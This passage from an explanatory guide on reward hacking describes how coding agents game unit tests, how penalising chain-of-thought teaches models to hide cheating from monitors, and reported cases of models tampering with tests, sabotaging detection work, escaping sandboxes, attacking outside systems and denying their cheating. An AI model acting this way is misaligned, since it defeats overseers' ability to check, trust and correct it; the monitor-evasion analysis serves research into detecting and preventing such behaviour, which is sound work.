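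The list may still be long. For the vacuum, it includes reversing, scraping and driving in circles on an empty patch of carpet, and a repair aimed at one of these doesn't fix the others. Replacing the reward for speed with one for newly covered floor would deal with the circling and any other way of driving fast without cleaning. Similarly, Whidden's repair to the *Pokémon Red* agent worked at the first attempt because a higher novelty threshold dealt with the moving water, flowers and people all at once.

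Repairs can also create new mismatches between the reward and the agent's purpose. The walls in hide-and-seek made a new exploit possible, and a reward for moving forward would favour the wrong behaviour on a twisty enough path.

A repair that relies on a trained model has weak points that the designers didn't choose. In the video game *Road Runner*, learning agents tend to die deliberately near the end of the first level to replay it and collect more points. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a neural network on human examples to block the actions that led to these deaths. The agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen, where the network sometimes failed to stop it from getting itself killed.

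Even when no exploits turn up, some may remain. If designers train an agent from scratch n times and find no exploit, they can be 95 percent confident that the chance of one appearing in a training run is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs this is about 26 percent, and for a hundred it is about 3 percent. The calculation assumes that somebody would recognise an exploit if they saw it. It also applies only to the same algorithm, environment and amount of training, so designers who switch to a more capable agent have to start counting again. Dharna and colleagues advise that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation", which seems right for any agent whose mistakes would be serious.

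### Testing again after a repair

Before retraining, the designers can score behaviours by hand again with the repaired reward. Their list should now include every exploit they have found so far and some good behaviours that the repair might discourage, such as backing out of a corner.

After repairing the reward, designers should train a new agent from scratch. Continuing to train the old agent takes less compute, but that agent starts with its old behaviour and may settle on something close to it. A new agent gives a better idea of what behaviour the repaired reward favours.

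If the environment has changed, any agent used for comparison needs retraining too. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) compares rewards for agents that defend a simulated computer network. The baseline agent had won an earlier competition, but its scores came from a version of the simulator with two bugs. One made an attack fail on two of the machines, and the other made the agent's first observation indicate that an attacker had scanned every machine. The researchers retrained the baseline on the corrected version. With its old scores, they could not have separated the effect of a new reward from the effect of the bug fixes.

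For the same reason, it is better to test the parts of a repair separately. In Osei's grid, that would mean training four agents for the same number of episodes: one with the penalty, one with the demonstrations, one with both and one with neither. Each should have several training runs, preferably on several layouts. If the agent with only the demonstrations did as well as the one with both, the penalty would be unnecessary.

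Penalties may fall after a repair because the agent has stopped the bad behaviour, or because it has found a way to do it that the sensor doesn't register. Penalising what a language model writes in its reasoning carries the same risk. The designers should therefore also confirm the repair in other ways, such as by looking at the furniture or lifting the rug.

Tests can also lose their value when they are used to select agents. In a 2011 experiment on simulated evolution, researchers wanted to prevent mutations that made organisms reproduce faster. The software tried each mutation in a separate test environment and rejected it if the organism reproduced too quickly there. Organisms evolved that could recognise the test environment and did not reproduce in it. The researchers removed the cues that identified the test, and organisms then evolved that reproduced only some of the time, at random,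 so some passed by luck. Designers who keep repairing and retraining an agent until it passes the same test are selecting agents in much the same way, so they should hold back a few tests until they have finished making changes.

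## Language-model agents graded by tests and monitors

When developers train a language model to program, the reward sensor is usually a set of unit tests. The model is an agent that can read and edit files, run programs and see their output. When it stops, software runs the tests and typically gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Passing the tests is a proxy for what the developers want, which is a program that works for the people who will use it.

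### From test results to behaviour

A common training method has the model attempt each task several times. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) used groups of eight attempts. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Training then makes an attempt more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

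Suppose one attempt in each group of eight passes the tests by cheating.

| Task | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Failures | Average reward | Advantage of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

An honest pass has the same advantage as a dishonest one because both get the same test result. On the easy task, training encourages cheating only slightly, and it encourages each of the six honest attempts just as much. On the impossible task, it encourages only cheating, and does so seven times as strongly as on the easy task. A task can become impossible by accident, for example if someone mistypes the expected answer in a test.

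This fits Anthropic's experience developing the Claude models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour if they allow cheating or can't be solved without it.

### What tests miss

Suppose an agent has to write a program that calculates the delivery charge for a parcel, and ten tests each give a weight and the correct charge. The table shows the reward for four behaviours under three ways of grading. The hidden tests use weights the agent has never seen.

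| What the agent does | Tests in the agent's own folder | Clean copy of the same tests | Clean copy plus hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stores the ten expected charges | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the tests so that they always pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes a correct program, but deletes a colleague's files to make room | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Storing the charges exploits a blind spot, since the ten tests give the same results whether or not the program works for an eleventh parcel. Editing the tests is tampering. The deleted files are another blind spot, which more tests of the program would not reveal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a real agent did something similar in a safety test. It had to free up space in a shared store of program files, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still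 using.

Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that software checking only the final answer to a math problem gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

An agent can also look up the answers. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark, Reward-Hacking Agents, that separates this from tampering. Its agents train machine-learning models, and a single test score measures their success. An agent can raise the score by tampering with how the software calculates or reports it, or by training on data reserved for the test. The two need different safeguards, because restoring the original scoring code would undo the tampering but not the training on test data.

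In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can have a second model, called a monitor, check this reasoning for signs of cheating. If the monitor works, it seems natural to lower the first model's reward whenever the monitor finds such signs.

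In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model they were training on programming tasks had learned two general ways to pass without doing the work. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught about 95 percent of these cases when it could read the reasoning, compared with about 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. After a little training, the agent cheated less and solved more tasks properly. After more training, it still cheated a great deal but had stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating.

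When an agent wrote about a shortcut and then took it, the penalty could train it either to take the shortcut less often or to write about it less often. Either change would avoid the penalty, but only the second would keep the reward for passing the tests.

Google later did something similar by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

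If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about 10 percent.

This was one run, and the features of a solution are only a rough sign of hacking. But Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. That makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

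Anthropic avoids training on written reasoning for the same reason, but found in 2026 that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to do it anyway. Developers therefore need to check which text their reward code receives, as well as having a policy against the practice.

#### Reasoning that was never informative

A model's written reasoning may not reveal cheating even if training never rewards or penalizes that reasoning. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models on the same prompts but with different rewards. In each pair, one reward matched the prompt and the other contradicted it. Neither reward depended on the written reasoning.

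They used three tasks:

- Length: the prompt sets a word limit, and the wrong reward is for exceeding it.
- Judging: the model scores two answers that people like equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model, and the wrong reward is for preferring Gemini.
- Coding: the prompt asks for a program that passes all its tests, and the wrong reward is for passing some but not all of them.

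The models with the wrong rewards learned to exceed the word limit every time, to favour Gemini in at least 93 percent of cases, and to write partly working programs in 59 to 67 percent. Some of those programs were ordinary mistakes, since the models with the right reward also wrote partly working programs in 11 to 15 percent of cases.

A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the hacks on average. In the length task, the models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the limit, but their answers could still be three times too long. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to the models reasoning about what is in the prompt, which doesn't mention the reward. Training can still change what the models produce.

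The monitor did not see the finished answers, so the 18 percent figure measures how much the reasoning revealed, not how well the models could hide. A word count would have caught every overlong answer. The rewards are also stranger than most real ones, because a real coding reward would not penalise a program for passing every test. The results may differ from those of OpenAI's experiment because the kind of cheating was different. Writing too much takes no planning, but finding a way around a test suite does, and OpenAI's model did that planning in writing.

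Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make the reasoning more informative without knowing the hack in advance. They collected attempts that had earned different rewards and had a language model guess from them what the reward favoured. They kept the guess that most helped an untrained model earn reward and added it to the training prompts. Their measures of how much the reasoning revealed rose by an average of 24 or 42 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Models trained this way still hacked, but they wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution", which let a monitor see the hacking.

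### A monitor that catches some violations

Suppose that breaking a rule gains an agent g points, that a monitor catches the violation with probability p, and that the penalty is L points. Breaking the rule pays on average if

g > pL.

The vacuum cleaner's rear bumper had to register more than 40 percent of collisions for the same reason.

A monitor also raises false alarms, which penalise honest agents. If it flags a fraction f of honest attempts, cheating has the higher expected reward when g > (p − f)L. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports how well language-model judges detect cheating on programming tasks when 5 percent of honest attempts set off an alarm. Suppose an agent that works honestly passes 30 percent of the time and one that cheats always passes, so the gain from cheating is 0.7.

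| What the judge sees | Cheating caught | Penalty needed to deter it | Honest agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, and the instruction to cheat | 82% | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning only | 62% | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Actions only | 44% | 1.8 | 0.21 |

The first row is unrealistic because the agents in this collection cheated on instruction, and a monitor wouldn't normally find such an instruction. The other two rows show how much a judge depends on the agent's reasoning. An agent whose reasoning has become uninformative needs a 50% larger penalty.

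A penalty that deters cheating on one task may fail on a harder one. The gain from cheating is largest on impossible tasks, where honest work never succeeds and the gain is 1. With a judge that sees only actions, the penalty then has to be about 2.6 to make cheating no better than honest work. With a penalty of 1.8, an agent that cheats still earns 0.21 on average, while an honest one loses 0.09 to false alarms.

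A monitor's average catch rate can also mislead. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of common violations but only 10 percent of a rare kind, and the common ones make up 90 percent of all violations. It catches 86.5 percent overall. If a violation adds 0.7 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 1.8, then, ignoring false alarms, a common violation lowers the reward by about 1 on average and a rare one raises it by about 0.5. Training will therefore make the rare kind common, and the overall catch rate will fall towards 10 percent even though the monitor hasn't changed.

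Using a monitor to find broken tasks seems better than using it to penalise the agent. If a flag leads someone to repair the tests, the repair also removes the reward for cheating that the monitor missed. Discarding only the flagged attempts would leave that reward in place. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training environments. The monitor can stop an agent from trying to escape, and Anthropic modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

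Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that using a large model to judge one attempt costs about a cent, which adds up over millions of attempts. Their small detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much and caught 83 percent of cheating in attempts with visible reasoning. A version trained on actions alone caught 23 percent. The small detector is a cheap way to decide which attempts deserve a closer look, but it relies even more heavily on what the agent writes.

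### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can learn much more than how to cheat. They took a pretrained model, told it about some ways of cheating through invented documents or prompts, and trained it in real programming environments where those methods worked.

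The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users in tests and to reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. Training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

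When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, the model cheated in over 99 percent of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches the model to break rules more generally, whereas a model with permission to cheat is still doing as it was told.

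Yan and Hewitt's method also puts what the reward favours into the prompt, although they did it to make the model's reasoning more revealing. In both cases, the mismatch between the prompt and the reward seems to cause some of the harm, and developers who can't correct the reward can reduce the mismatch by changing the prompt. The model still learns to cheat, though, so developers need to test that it stops when the prompt doesn't give it permission.

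Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards, without showing any examples, could increase or decrease reward hacking. They present the work as preliminary.

#### Eighty flawed environments

In a larger experiment in 2026, Anthropic trained a model of its Opus class on 80 real training environments, each of which a model had exploited in an earlier run or a reviewer had found exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and was willing to do harm to get them. In simulations where another language model played the computer systems, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat.

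Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training, and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree, which is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had also tested a model trained for as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, because long training on difficult agent tasks might itself make a model more single-minded.

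The mixture was also far worse than a normal one. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10 percent for faults of all kinds, including configuration errors. The experiment shows what a model can learn if every environment is exploitable, but not how much harm a few such environments do. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments it missed contributed to its own incidents that summer, but calls this a hypothesis. The growth in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in OpenAI's o3 model may have a similar cause, though they didn't trace it to flawed tasks.

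In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding many caveats to its answers, because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave credit for them. Anthropic changed the training environments and resumed training from a copy of the model saved three days earlier, before it had learned these habits.

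### How often current models cheat

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it goes outside those limits or breaks a rule to reach its goal. Every model tried to cheat without being prompted to.

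Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance alone could easily shift each figure by two or three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concludes that the details of training matter as well. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model that looked for cheating may have missed some.

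When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the action at all. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It gives rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Other tracker figures come from news reports. Faisal reports 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and InternetUA reports 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

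Cheating rates vary very widely between models, even within one company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in most runs, but developers evidently know how to train a model that seldom cheats in this test. The AISI and Gray Swan figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI's tasks are about hacking and Gray Swan's are ordinary work. The drop from 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol may be partly or wholly due to differences between the tests.

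### What a low rate leaves open

An average cheating rate of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in 20 percent of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. For someone whose work resembles that scenario, the relevant rate is 20 percent. Even if the cheating is spread evenly, an agent that completes 10,000 tasks a day would cheat on about 80 of them.

The result also depends on what the scenarios contain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-6.2 Astra, launched forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had. A supply-chain attack targets software that other organisations rely on. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so it measured what the model would attempt, not what a customer would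 see. Gray Swan's figure doesn't show whether OpenAI greatly improved the later model or whether that model behaves well on ordinary tasks and badly in simulated hacking.

A rate also doesn't measure how bad the worst case is, because it counts looking up an answer on the internet the same as trying to get into the testing infrastructure. The model tried the latter in one of AISI's tests, which was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. It wrote and ran code on a service outside AISI's systems to try to get in. It did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

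Developers have also been surprised after their own tests looked reassuring. Anthropic writes about its incidents in summer 2026 that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. A task like this can expose a model that cheats only when honest work fails, which would look honest in any test where all the tasks are solvable.

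Very low cheating rates are hard to measure. The judges in the table above wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest attempts. If a model never cheated, they would still flag about 5 percent of its attempts, so they could not confirm a rate of 0.8 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting opportunities to cheat in programming tasks, so that software can detect with certainty whether an agent has used one. This method does not detect cheating that uses other opportunities.

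These rates describe what models do, but the gap between purpose and reward lies in the grader. A model that never edits its tests may still have permission to edit them. If developers train it further with the same tests, and one attempt in a million edits them, the algorithm will reinforce that attempt. Somebody therefore has to examine the tests to find out whether the gap has closed.

### Choosing a repair

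The easiest repair is usually to run the tests from a clean copy that the agent can't reach. This makes editing the tests pointless, as the parcel example shows, and has almost no effect on agents that don't tamper with the tests. Atinafu and Cohen also start every attempt in a fresh workspace and record which files the agent opens and changes, which helps detect agents that read the answers. The separation has to hold, however, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic now recommends that testers first have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and with no internet access.

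Hidden tests reduce the reward for storing answers but are less useful for catching an agent that has done so. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and compared hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little. One likely reason is that honest attempts with bugs also fail hidden tests, so a failure doesn't show that the agent cheated. That matters less in training, where neither a buggy program nor a cheating one should be rewarded. Hidden tests also need replacing occasionally, since an agent that trains against them for long enough can learn what they miss from the reward alone.

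Several checks are better than one if they miss different things. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two ways of finding cheats, a language-model monitor and a search among runs with unusually high scores. The monitor found four cases, and the search found three, two of which the monitor had also found. If the monitor caught two thirds of all cases, the total would be six, and both methods would have missed one. This estimate rests on very few cases, and the true total would be higher if both methods tended to miss the same ones. METR, which evaluates AI models, warns that its count may be a significant underestimate.

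METR also found that people can disagree about what counts as cheating. On one task, agents often wrongly assumed that they had been given the answers to a set of programming problems. Clearer instructions help in such cases. Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an agent given the second version may conclude that any connection it finds isn't real. Researchers can use Efroni's planted cheats to test whether instructions also prevent kinds of cheating they don't mention.

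Repairing or removing broken tasks addresses the cause directly, because an agent gains little from cheating when honest work succeeds. It is also the fix that takes the most work. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, rebuilt the software that runs them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before further use in training. The company had been producing environments faster than its people and software could check them.

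A list of known faults makes such reviews quicker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied past cases of cheating on tests for AI agents and turned the eight recurring flaws they found into a checklist for test designers. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, built tasks around shortcuts that occur naturally, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored alongside the task. Reviewers could look for the same shortcuts in training tasks.

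Developers with limited time should probably start with the impossible tasks, which encourage cheating most strongly, and move the tests out of the agent's reach. Hidden tests and monitors can then deal with the remaining cheating, but people still have to act on the monitors' warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary.
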